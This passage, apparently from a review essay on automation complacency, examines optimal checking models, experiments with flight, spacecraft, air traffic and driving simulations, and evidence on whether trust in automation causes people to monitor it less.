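T = √(2k/(cr)).

With c = 1 and k = 0.5, the observer should check about every 24 seconds if there is one failure every 600 seconds, and about every 245 seconds if there is one every 60,000 seconds. The best checking rate therefore falls by a factor of ten when failures become a hundred times rarer. The average delay before the observer notices a failure rises from 12 seconds to about two minutes. An experimenter who counted only failures noticed within ten seconds would report a detection rate of 41% in the first case and 4% in the second, although the observer checked at the best possible rate in both.

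Other failures disappear by themselves, like the gauge faults in the 1993 experiment. In the second example, each failure is visible for only w seconds and catching it is worth V. The chance that a failure is visible at any moment is about rw, so a check is worth rVw on average. Checking is worthwhile only if rVw is greater than k. With V = 50, w = 10 and k = 0.5, checking is worthwhile at six failures an hour, when each check is worth 0.83. At one failure an hour, a check is worth only 0.14, so the observer should not check at all.

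The best policy changes abruptly between six failures an hour and one. At six, the observer should check every ten seconds and will catch every failure. At one, an observer following the best policy will miss them all. The break-even point is 3.6 failures an hour. In practice the change is more gradual, because each look takes time and usually takes more away from other work as looks become more frequent. Still, an observer who detects no failures can be following the best policy, and no one can tell from the detection rate alone whether that is the case.

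The formula also gives some support to the complaint about design, because two design changes could make checking worthwhile without the operator becoming more careful. If the sign of failure stayed on display for 60 seconds instead of ten, a check would be worth 0.83 at one failure an hour, which is enough to justify looking. Moving the display to where the operator can see it at a glance would also work, if that brought the cost of a check below 0.14.

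But the argument is a weaker excuse for missing a lasting failure than a brief one. On the Royal Majesty, even an officer who checked very seldom had time to find the fault, and checking took very little effort compared with the harm of running aground. The hourly position plots might mean that the officers checked the satellite receiver often enough, but they don't excuse neglecting the radio-based one.

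Finding r, c, k, V and w for a real job takes far more work than making them up. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to find them for the flight simulation used in much of the complacency research, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). Outside the laboratory, people may not agree on how serious a missed failure is.

### Optimal for whom?

The optimal rate of checking depends on the payoffs, which may differ between the person who checks and the people the machine can harm. A hospital may reprimand a nurse who finishes her rounds late but never find out that she missed a brief pump fault. If catching a fault is worth 50 to her and there is one fault an hour, then by the second formula she should not look. If catching it is worth 500 to the patient, the expected benefit of each check is about 1.4, more than the 0.5 lost by making it, so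 she should look every ten seconds. A nurse who never looks is therefore eutactic by her own payoffs but extremely complacent by the patient's.

This is a serious gap in the argument, because "optimal" sounds like praise, yet a pilot's attention could be optimal for the airline's bonus scheme and still not protect passengers. In an experiment, the instructions and scoring serve as the payoffs, so the 1993 participants who put tracking and fuel first may have been eutactic, or optimal, by that standard.

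Moray and Inagaki's supporters can answer that the gap is a reason to look at the employer, who decides how many beds the nurse covers and how late she may finish. Still, nobody is watching the patient's pump, so the warning about poor monitoring can be true even when the operator has acted reasonably.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance describes, would drop the label "complacency" and ask about risk instead. She distinguishes people who do not perceive a risk from those who perceive it correctly and accept it. If an operator knowingly accepted a risk, the investigator should ask whom it endangered. A worker who stands too near a railway line mainly risks his own life, while a pilot who skips a check also risks the lives of everyone else on board.

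### When the operator is wrong about the machine

A different problem for Moray and Inagaki is that some people don't perceive the risk. Their sensible observer rarely looks because the machine rarely fails, but operators have to act on how often they believe it fails. Suppose an operator in the first example thinks the machine fails once every 60,000 seconds, when it fails once every 600. He checks every 245 seconds and believes he is being prudent. Failures go unseen for an average of two minutes instead of 12 seconds, and his total costs are five times what they could be.

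Smaller mistakes do surprisingly little harm. In the same example, checking half as often or twice as often as the best rate raises the total loss by only 25%. Calling someone who checks half as often complacent would overstate the problem. The worry is about beliefs that are wrong by a large factor, which people can easily form from experience with a machine that usually works.

British rail accident investigators described how people become complacent after things go well, in a case that had nothing to do with automation. In May 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their site while trains were running. Nothing went wrong, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch, and a train nearly hit them. All of them agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. One safe walk was almost no evidence about the risk, and even a long record can be weaker evidence than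 it seems. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an operator who has seen a machine run for 1,000 hours without a failure still can't rule out that it fails about once every 330 hours.

The operator's record of failures may also be wrong. An operator who rarely looks will see few of the failures that go away on their own, and may conclude that the machine is reliable. In the second example, an observer who believes there is one failure an hour never checks, so may never find out that there are six. Both formulas treat the failure rate as known. But operators also learn about the machine's reliability each time they look, so someone who is unsure of the rate has a reason to look more often than the formulas suggest, at least at first.

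To apply Moray's standard, investigators must therefore decide which failure rate to use. If they use the true rate, they will call people complacent for not knowing something they couldn't have known. If they use the rate the operator believed, anyone who trusts a machine enough will count as eutactic, even if that trust is unfounded. A fairer choice is the rate a careful person would have estimated from the available evidence, including training and maintenance records. This also restores part of the older definition from NASA's reporting system, in which a complacent person assumes *without good grounds* that all is well. The nurse can't work out the rate of a rare fault from one pump, but the manufacturer may have records from thousands. If it doesn't share the rate, it leaves her to guess how often she should check.

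## Experiments that compare actual checking with a standard

Parasuraman and Manzey and their critics could both accept a test for complacency only if it recorded how people check the machine and compared that with a standard. Several teams have tried to do this, but they chose very different standards, and much of the argument about their results is over whether those standards were fair.

### A cost for each way of dividing attention

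Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, engineers at the University of Toronto, repeated the flight simulation experiment that Parasuraman and his colleagues ran in 1993. They added an eye tracker and asked participants to rate their trust in the aid, so they could examine trust, looking and detection separately in the same people. Participants with an aid whose reliability was high and constant again monitored poorly overall.

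Bagheri and Jamieson then developed the kind of standard Moray had asked for. Their model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so researchers can compare what people did with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to the data, people with the constant, highly reliable aid had the monitoring strategy with the higher penalty.

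The most efficient strategy was the same however reliable the aid was. This is surprising because Moray had argued that a more reliable source needs checking less often. Leaving reliability out of a standard makes sense only if people must check the gauges just as often whatever the aid does. In the 1993 design, the gauges went wrong sixteen times every ten minutes for everyone, each fault lasted ten seconds, and only the share of faults that the aid caught differed. Someone who has to see every fault that the aid misses must look about every ten seconds, whether the aid misses two faults in ten minutes or seven.

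That assumes that the penalty for a miss is large compared with the penalty for a look. By the formula for brief failures, a look is worth a thirtieth of the value of a catch with the good aid, which fails twice every ten minutes, and about a ninth with the poor aid, which fails seven times. If the penalty for a look is less than a thirtieth of the value of a catch, the best policy is to look every ten seconds with either aid. If it is a fifteenth, the best policy is to watch the poor aid closely and ignore the good one. Moray's principle and the model's result are therefore compatible, and which applies depends on penalties that the experimenter has to choose.

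Bagheri and Jamieson thought that complacency was the wrong explanation, although the model seems at first to support the warning. If the right amount of looking is the same for everyone, people with a good aid can't justify looking less by pointing to its record. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency is supposed to grow as a machine keeps working, so complacent people should start out careful and drift away from the best strategy. These participants moved towards it, as people do when they are learning to manage several tasks at once.

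This improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that good experience with a machine steadily wears down attention. It fits better with premature cognitive commitment, although on that account an attitude formed at first use should have hardened. The improvement may also have depended on the aid's frequent failures, which gave people repeated reasons to watch it. In the 1993 experiment, moreover, the gap in detection between the constant and the varying aid grew with time.

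A single cost figure also doesn't show the direction of the error. Someone who stares at the gauges while the target drifts can have the same cost as someone who never looks at the gauges. Moray would call the first person sceptical and only the second complacent. A falling cost shows that people are dividing their attention better, but not necessarily that they are watching the automation more.

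### Every reading that a diagnosis needs

In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published an experiment in which 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something went wrong, an automated aid named the fault and recommended a repair. Before accepting the diagnosis, participants could check it against readings from the system, such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers worked out which readings someone would need to verify each diagnosis, a standard that required no estimate of costs. They measured complacency by how many of those readings each participant skipped.

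The researchers gave half the participants some wrong diagnoses during training and told the other half only that the aid could be wrong. Neither group checked everything afterwards, but the participants who had received wrong diagnoses came closer to doing so. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis in the experiment, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. These five had checked less than the others.

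This is better evidence for the warning than a count of missed gauges, because the researchers measured checking separately from errors and found that low checking went with the error it should produce. The results also give critics some support. Everyone fell short of the standard, yet about four people in five rejected the wrong diagnosis, so an incomplete check was usually enough even when the diagnosis was wrong. With only 24 participants, the 21% who did not reject it is a rough figure, and the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 40%.

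Manzey continued this work with Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch in experiments published in 2012. People checked incompletely no matter how much of the work the aid did for them. A failure of the aid also changed their behaviour more than a period of good performance did, so trainers may be able to offset a long run of successes with a few staged failures.

The same three researchers reported an odder result in 2011, from people who used such an aid after a night without sleep. The tired participants checked the aid more carefully than they did when rested, perhaps to compensate because they doubted themselves. The result suggests that rested people could check more than they do, but it is harder to say whether they should.

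### Is a full check the best policy or only the most thorough one?

The critics' best reply to the spacecraft studies is that looking at every reading is the maximum amount of checking, which is not always the best amount. Checking takes time, and an operator with other work to do may be right to stop early.

In an invented example, fully checking a diagnosis takes four readings of five seconds each. The aid is wrong once in fifty times, and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes ten minutes. A full check takes 20 seconds and saves an average of 12, so it isn't worth doing. But if one of the readings exposes four out of five wrong diagnoses, checking it alone takes five seconds and saves an average of 9.6. The other three readings together take 15 seconds and save only 2.4 more. The best policy is then to check only that one reading, but someone who did so would seem to have skipped three quarters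 of the necessary checks.

How much checking is best depends on the stakes. If a wrong diagnosis wastes two hours instead of ten minutes, the last three readings save about 29 seconds on average, and a full check is best. On a real spacecraft, where a wrong repair could leave the crew without oxygen, hardly anyone would defend skipping a five-second reading. Defenders can say that participants should have acted as if the crew were real, but critics can answer that participants knew nobody would suffocate, and that their behaviour is weak evidence of how people act when they have something to lose.

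The effect of training can also be read both ways. Experiencing wrong diagnoses may have stopped people from being complacent, or it may have given them reason to think that the aid was often wrong, in which case checking more was a sensible response to new evidence. The other group had heard that the aid could fail, but that could mean once in ten diagnoses or once in a million.

To separate these explanations, researchers could tell people how often the aid fails, vary how long a reading takes and the penalty for a wrong repair, and see whether people adjust their checking as much as the best policy requires. Someone who checked too little under every combination would be complacent by a standard that Moray could accept. Recent experiments of this kind are hard to find. The spacecraft studies show that people check less than they could and that those who check least make the most errors,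 but they don't show that the average participant checked too little.

### Controllers with and without an aid

Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman used a different standard, which was how well people do the same kind of work without automation. In experiments published in 2005, experienced air traffic controllers watched simulated traffic for aircraft on course to come too close together, sometimes with an aid that pointed out such conflicts. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload while it worked. But when it missed a conflict, controllers using it were worse at detecting that conflict than controllers working without it.

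The eye movements help explain this. Controllers who missed the conflict while using the aid had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. This links looking to detection in a way the 1993 experiment could not, and it does so in people whose job is to detect conflicts.

However, manual work is a questionable standard for how much someone with an aid should look. An aid is meant to free attention for other things, so a controller who looks at the radar as much as before has gained little from it. Manual work is a fairer standard for results. If controllers catch more conflicts overall with the aid, it may be worth using despite its occasional misses, and if they catch fewer, they would be better off without it. Which of these happens depends on how often the aid fails, and the experimenters chose that rate. Comparing controllers with each other also doesn't show why some looked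 less. They might have relied more on the aid, or worked more slowly and had less time for the radar.

### Three displays of different reliability

Moray's account predicts that someone watching several machines at once will, other things being equal, look most at the one that fails most. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Each person did this under both high and low workload while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

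The worst display failed six times as often as the best. If failures last until somebody notices them and are equally serious on every display, the best checking rate is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so participants should have looked at the worst display about two and a half times as often as the best. Instead they divided their attention about equally among all three displays throughout the experiment. The share of failures they detected also hardly changed with reliability, as you would expect if they looked at each display equally often.

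Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people start from "system-wide trust", treating a group of displays as one system instead of judging each on its record. People gave the displays equal attention, which fits neither side well. If reliability bred complacency display by display, they should have neglected the 95% display, and if they were good at allocating their looks, they should have favoured the 70% display. Equal attention could still be exactly right under Bagheri and Jamieson's model, because whether it is sensible or wasteful depends on how serious a miss is.

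Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. People can inspect and reject a false alarm because it appears on the display, but a miss changes nothing there, so only someone who is already checking will find it. Reliability figures that combine the two kinds of error hide this difference. A designer who reduces false alarms by allowing more misses may be replacing errors that people usually catch with ones they often overlook.

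People were also worse at detecting failures under the high workload, which agrees with the 1993 result. Both sides would expect this, since having less attention to spare can explain it without any increase in trust. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) cites earlier work in which a harder tracking task led people to look less at the automated monitoring task and to trust the automation less.

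### Looking without seeing

The sampling argument depends on observers taking in the information when they look. If people can look straight at a failure and not notice it, a standard for how often to look covers only part of good monitoring.

In the gauge experiments, Singh and colleagues had already moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, but monitoring stayed poor. In 1997, Duley and colleagues went further and laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone following the target had the gauges in front of them. The effect remained, so people were missing failures right where they were looking. This is hard to explain as a sensible decision to check the gauges less often, because checking them no longer required looking away from the tracking task. A critic can still say that reading a pointer takes mental effort even when the eyes don't have to move, and that people spent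 that effort on tracking.

Airline pilots have also looked at the information they needed without acting on it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. In one scenario, the researchers put the automatic flight system into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the right mode was on before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had stayed level.

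A researcher who counted looks would conclude that those nine pilots had checked the label. They may not have taken in what it said, or they may have read it correctly but not known what that mode would do, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than vigilance. The researchers saw this problem and asked the pilots how each mode behaves. The distinction matters to an airline because telling pilots to look at the label more often would not help someone who has already looked and does not understand it.

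Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why the eyes are an unreliable guide to attention. Pilots' minds wander to a holiday or a family problem while their eyes rest on an instrument. A pilot may also face a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. People who concentrate on one thing can also miss another in the same place. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers followed part of the action in a video, and almost half could fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

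Eye trackers can also make people seem less attentive than they are. A pilot may notice a moving airspeed scale from the corner of the eye without the tracker recording a look. So the number of recorded looks can overstate or understate what someone knows, and researchers can't correct for this just by asking for more looks.

Researchers often summarise eye movements as the share of time that people spend looking at a display, but this share doesn't show how long they go between looks. Someone who spends 10% of an hour on a gauge might glance at it for five seconds out of every 50, or might stare at it for the first six minutes and ignore it for the next 54. Only the person who keeps glancing has much chance of catching a brief fault in the second half of the hour. Sampling theory is about the gaps between looks, so a test of it has to measure those gaps. Mumaw and Billman call this measure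 "neglect latency" and point out that the ideal gap changes during a flight, because instrument readings change faster in some phases than in others.

They recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, including what pilots say, what they know and, above all, what they do. A pilot who corrects the mode has almost certainly seen and understood it. The critics wanted researchers to stop relying on such outcomes, but this method pairs them with a record of where the pilot looked. An investigator who has both can tell a pilot who never looked from one who looked and did not act.

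### People who read the evidence and still follow the aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch also found, in their spacecraft simulation, that some participants called up all the readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and followed it anyway. By the 2008 standard, these participants had checked perfectly. The researchers concluded that people can follow wrong advice because they check too little, because they see the contrary evidence but discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in.

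An operator can sometimes reasonably ignore a single reading that contradicts an automated aid. Suppose that the aid is right 96% of the time and that the operator misreads a gauge one time in ten. If one reading contradicts the aid, there is still about a 73% chance that the aid is right and the operator misread the gauge. If a second independent reading also contradicts the aid, the chance that the aid is wrong rises to about 77%. These participants had seen several readings that all contradicted the aid, so ignoring them is much harder to defend, unless the participants had good reason to think that the readings shared a common fault.

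Similar calculations can show how much weight people should give to an aid, and people often give it too little. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance. But as in earlier studies, people using these aids fell well short of the best performance they could have reached by combining the aid's answer with their own judgement.

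A hypothetical person who is right 77% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, could at best reach about 78% with the 60% aid, about 88% with the 85% aid, and just over 96% with the 96% aid. The last figure is barely better than the aid's own, so someone with that aid should nearly always follow it. People in experiments of this kind do move towards the aid's answer, but they rely on a good aid less than the computed optimum requires.

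That is a serious counterexample to any general claim that people defer too much to reliable machines. But it does not settle the argument about monitoring. People in these experiments had the evidence in front of them for every judgement and no second task to distract them, whereas the controllers who missed a conflict had to decide whether to look at all.

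## Whether high trust causes poor monitoring

The usual explanation for why people fail to monitor a machine is that they trust it. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an article for designers of AI tools, calls trust the "prerequisite" of complacency. On this account, a reliable machine makes people trust it, people who trust it monitor it less, and people who monitor it less miss more of its failures. Any of these three steps could be false even if the other two are true, and trust explains the missed failures only if all three hold.

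There is good evidence that people trust automation more when it is more reliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined effects from 30 studies that compared conditions and 16 that reported correlations. Features of the automation changed trust by about half a standard deviation on average, and their correlation with trust was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Reliability is only one of these features, so the figures are a rough guide to its effect.

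Some evidence also suggests that people miss failures because they look at their displays less. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. However, some airline pilots have looked directly at a label showing the wrong mode and done nothing. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether trust makes people look less.

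Even if reliability raises trust, trust reduces looking, and less looking reduces detection, the combined effect may be weak. Suppose that reliability and trust correlate at 0.41, trust and looking at −0.3, and looking and detection at 0.4. The last two numbers are invented, but correlations of that size are fairly large for psychology. If reliability affected detection only through this chain, and each relation were linear, reliability and detection would correlate at about −0.05, which is too small for most people to notice. The gap in the 1993 experiment with three tasks, 33% against 82%, was far larger. Either trust has a much stronger effect on looking than −0.3, or something besides trust produced most of that gap.

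### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose the nurses on one ward have a drug pump that has run for years without a fault, while the pump on another ward stops every week. A researcher finds that the nurses with the reliable pump trust it more and check it less. Their trust may be why they check it less. But years of checks that found nothing could have taught them to check less, and could separately have led them to rate the pump highly on a questionnaire. In that case, persuading them to distrust the pump would lower their ratings without making them check it more often.

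Poor monitoring could also cause high trust, since a nurse who rarely checks the pump will miss the brief faults that would give her reason to distrust it.

Workload may also affect both trust and looking, though researchers disagree about its effect on trust. In the work that Sato cited, a harder tracking task lowered both. But *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) cites research in which a higher workload raised trust.

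To show that high trust causes poor monitoring, researchers have to change trust and nothing else. They would randomly assign people to conditions that raise or lower their trust, and keep the machine, its failures, people's other work and their amount of experience the same. Then they would record where people looked and which failures they caught. If the more trusting group looked at the machine less, experience and workload could not explain the difference.

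A correlation between trust and monitoring is enough for some purposes. In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) had people supervise a robot worker in an online study, and built models that estimate how likely someone is to monitor the robot at a given level of trust. An engineer could use such a model to estimate when a supervisor has stopped monitoring and send a reminder, and the estimate could be good even if trust has no influence on monitoring. But an employer who wants to know whether training people to trust automation less will make them monitor it needs evidence about whether trust affects monitoring.

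### What researchers had found by 2010

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by the University of Iowa engineers John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It places trust in a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

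Lee and See concluded in "Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (2004) that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, and that people tend to use machines they trust and reject those they don't. This leaves open whether trust makes people monitor less, because they can use a machine and still watch it closely.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, reported two experiments that measured both trust and monitoring. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, including an automation failure that occurred only once in three sessions. As the experimenters made the system more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it worse. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was poorest on the displays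 that demanded the most thought.

This result is consistent with the warning that high trust causes poor monitoring, but reliability could have changed trust and monitoring separately. A stricter test is whether people who trust a machine more monitor it less well than others using the same machine. Bailey and Scerbo found a link between trust and monitoring only when they pooled the two experiments.

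A critic and a defender of the warnings can each explain why the correlation appeared only when the experiments were pooled. If the true correlation is −0.2, a researcher needs nearly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so pooling may have revealed a real effect that each experiment was too small to show. But pooling can also create a correlation that exists in neither experiment. For example, people in one experiment might rate their trust at about 5 out of 10 and catch 80% of failures, while people in another, with a more reliable system and harder displays, rate it at about 8 and catch 50%. The pooled data would then show more trusting people catching fewer failures, even though trust may be unrelated to detection within each experiment.

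Bagheri and Jamieson used ratings to measure people's trust and an eye tracker to record where the same people looked. Few other researchers had measured both in the same people when *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* appeared in 2010. A separate line of work used personality questionnaires instead.

### Are some people prone to complacency?

In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire meant to measure "complacency potential", a lasting tendency to become complacent about machines. Respondents say, for example, whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. If people who like and trust machines in general are worse at monitoring a particular one, that would support the warning about overtrust, since they held these attitudes before the experiment.

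Scores on the scale correlated with the detection of automation failures, at −0.42, only after the researchers split participants at the median score. Such a split discards the differences between people in the same half, which usually makes a real relation harder to detect. A correlation that appears only after the split may therefore depend on the choice of analysis, and other researchers need to replicate it before anyone relies on it.

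Gawron reports the 2001 experiment with 40 undergraduates, which used the same scale. Students with high complacency scores did worse at monitoring the automated system, as expected, but they also did worse at tracking the target by hand. This counts against the idea that trust frees people to attend to their other work, because people who neglect the gauges to focus on the target should track it well.

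The scale may have been measuring something broader than trust. In the same experiment, scores on it correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday mental slips, such as forgetting why one entered a room, and at 0.60 with a scale of proneness to boredom. A student who is absent-minded and easily bored would probably do badly at most tasks, whether or not they involved automation. The investigators concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent, but we can't tell from these correlations whether trust is the relevant part of personality.

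Merritt and colleagues tried to improve on the old scale by writing ten new items, which they gave to 475 online workers along with several existing questionnaires. The new items measured two nearly unrelated attitudes, one about handing work to automation and one about whether automation needs watching. To measure monitoring, the researchers asked people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would check on the automation. The intervals in the table are based on the number of respondents.

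| What the questions were about | Correlation with intended monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Handing work to automation when busy | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.02 |
| Confidence in various machines (the 1993 scale) | −0.08 | −0.17 to 0.01 |
| A general tendency to trust machines | −0.15 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| High expectations of how automation performs | −0.25 | −0.33 to −0.16 |
| Whether automation needs watching | −0.38 | −0.45 to −0.30 |

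(The abstract gives the last figure as −0.42, but that number is a regression coefficient rather than a correlation.)

People who generally trust machines said they would monitor less, but general trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much respondents said they would monitor. The strongest predictor was agreement that constant monitoring "is a waste of time", which is almost the same as saying that one would not do much of it. That attitude correlated with general trust at only 0.16, so people seem to hold it for other reasons as well. The survey also recorded only what people expected to do in an imaginary self-driving car, which may differ from what they do after an hour in a real one.

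Expecting automation to perform well predicted lower monitoring somewhat better than a general readiness to trust did. High expectations here means agreeing, for example, that people can always count on automated systems to make accurate decisions.

### Trust and where people look

Later researchers more often measured monitoring by recording people's gaze instead of asking them how much they monitored. In 2016 Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tested 35 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself while the participants did another task that required them to look away from the road. People who reported more trust checked on the automation less often. When a person's trust rose during the session, that person also tended to check less often.

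That second result is stronger evidence because it compares people with themselves. A cautious temperament that made someone both distrustful and watchful would not change during the drive, so it could not explain the result. But experience could. As the minutes pass without trouble, people have reason to rate the car more highly and also find that they learn nothing new by looking up. The sample was also only 35 people, so an observed correlation of −0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.65 to −0.08.

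Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments in which an automated aid helped people monitor a display. Like Lee and See, they distinguished between trust based on the automation's performance (how well it does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). People with higher performance-based trust looked at the automated task less, but the researchers found no such correlation for trust based on process or purpose.

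This is the best evidence from gaze that trust and looking are negatively correlated, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers got the hypothesis from their own earlier experiments and then tested it on the same data. Data that suggested a hypothesis will tend to fit it, so a fresh sample would be a fairer test. Also, finding a correlation for one kind of trust but not for the others doesn't prove that the kinds differ, because the other correlations may have been too small to detect.

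If the difference is real, it supports Moray's view at least as much as the defenders'. Performance-based trust is close to an estimate of how often the machine gets things right. Moray's sensible observer looks less often at a machine she believes is reliable, which would produce this correlation. Goodwill towards the designers gives her no reason to look less often. So the finding, like the one about high expectations in the online survey, fits people who act on what they believe about the failure rate, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are right.

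Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions of tracking a target while monitoring a system, with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Over the sessions, performance-based trust rose and people looked less and less at the task that the aid supported. Trust based on process or purpose did not rise. The pattern was the same whether the researchers described the aid to participants as automation or as an autonomous system.

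Two averages that move in opposite directions over time are weak evidence that one drives the other, because people also became better practised over the same sessions, and probably more bored. The evidence would be stronger if the people whose trust rose most were also the ones whose looking fell most. Sato and colleagues interpret the results fairly favourably, as a sign that repeated experience can help people match their trust to what a system can do. Someone who believes the warning could describe the same pattern as growing complacency. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing how often people should check an aid that is wrong three times in ten, which can't be learned from a trust questionnaire.

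The same difficulty affects most of this research, because the studies measure how much people trust automation but not whether they trust it too much. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the capabilities of the automation. Reliability can be measured as, for example, the share of faults that an aid catches, but a trust score of 60 on a questionnaire that runs from 12 to 84 doesn't correspond to any particular share. Researchers can therefore rank people by trust but can't tell which of them trust the machine too much.

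### Changing trust directly

A driving simulator experiment comes close to the test that the correlational studies lack. Forty people took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Beforehand, one group received information intended to raise their trust in the car, and the other received information intended to lower it. Participants had another task to do between the situations that the researchers had planned. In one critical situation, the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

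The information produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the high-trust group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at their other task. In the critical situation, they took control about 1.2 seconds later on average than the low-trust group, and six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the low-trust group. With 20 drivers in each group, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

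Unlike the gaze studies, this experiment held nearly everything else fixed. The car performed the same way for both groups, the other task was the same, and neither group had driven the car before receiving the information. Differences in experience or workload therefore can't explain the result. The group that looked less also had the collisions. The experiment is good evidence linking trust to poor monitoring.

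But the researchers changed what drivers had been told, which could affect more than trust. Drivers who hear that the car is excellent may also take this as permission to attend to something else, and drivers who hear about its weaknesses may take this as an instruction to keep watch, however they feel about the car. The information would then directly change how much they looked, and their trust ratings would change alongside it. More trusting drivers did look less, but that correlation would appear whether or not trust caused the difference.

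Researchers could test whether high trust causes poor monitoring by changing trust without telling drivers anything about how well the car works or what they should do. For example, they could give the same car a warmer voice, check that drivers trust it more, and see whether they look at the road less. If they don't, monitoring probably depends mainly on information about the car's performance and little on how drivers feel about it.

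Someone who writes the manual for such a car can ignore this distinction, since overselling the car evidently makes people watch the road less. The distinction matters more for the dispute with Moray and Inagaki. A driver acts sensibly on the information he has if he watches less because a source he has reason to believe told him the car was dependable. If that information is misleading, whoever wrote it is mainly at fault. Defenders of the warnings can reply that the driver still hits the obstacle, even if he isn't mainly to blame.

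The experiment also lasted only 17 minutes. Introductory information probably influences people most before they have used the machine themselves, whereas the warning about overtrust mainly concerns people who have worked with a machine for months or years. It is harder to test whether a pilot's trust in a familiar autopilot has a similar effect, because researchers cannot randomly assign pilots to trust it for ten years.

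In experiments from 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students use an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. Students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, including when this was unwarranted.

These results support the claim that trust affects reliance, since the explanation did not improve the aid. But the students were deciding whether to accept an answer with the slide in front of them, and did not have to leave other work to check a display. An explanation may affect monitoring differently, because knowing why a machine fails can help people judge when to check it, as well as make them more forgiving of it. Merritt and colleagues cite work by Bagheri and Jamieson suggesting that complacency is more likely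 when people get no explanation of the aid's behaviour.

### Trust as an answer and trust as an action

The strongest apparent evidence against any effect of trust comes from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, but it concerns the use of automation, not monitoring. Ranes and colleagues tested 17 army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, on a simulation with four tasks: tracking a target, managing resources, watching a system for faults and handling radio communications. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% in the rest.

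Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they answered twelve about their trust in the automation they had just used. Those with a higher general tendency to trust also reported more trust after the trials. But neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they handed over a task unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. None of those relationships was close to statistically significant.

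The task and the workload, which a trust questionnaire would not measure, predicted the aviators' behaviour much better. They chose to hand over resource management on 59 of 68 occasions and tracking on 51, but system monitoring on only 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

With only 17 people, though, the failure to find a relation is only weak evidence that none exists. Even a measured correlation of zero between general trust and behaviour would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.48 and 0.48. The trials were also short, and people did not use the automation differently at the two levels of reliability, so the design may have been too weak to reveal an effect of trust.

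People who leave automation on may still be monitoring it. The laboratory recorded eye movements, which could have shown whether aviators who trusted the automation looked at it less, but the published analysis does not include them. Because using the automation did not make the work feel easier, Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it. This is a reasonable guess, but people can find a task tiring for many reasons, and effort ratings do not show where they looked.

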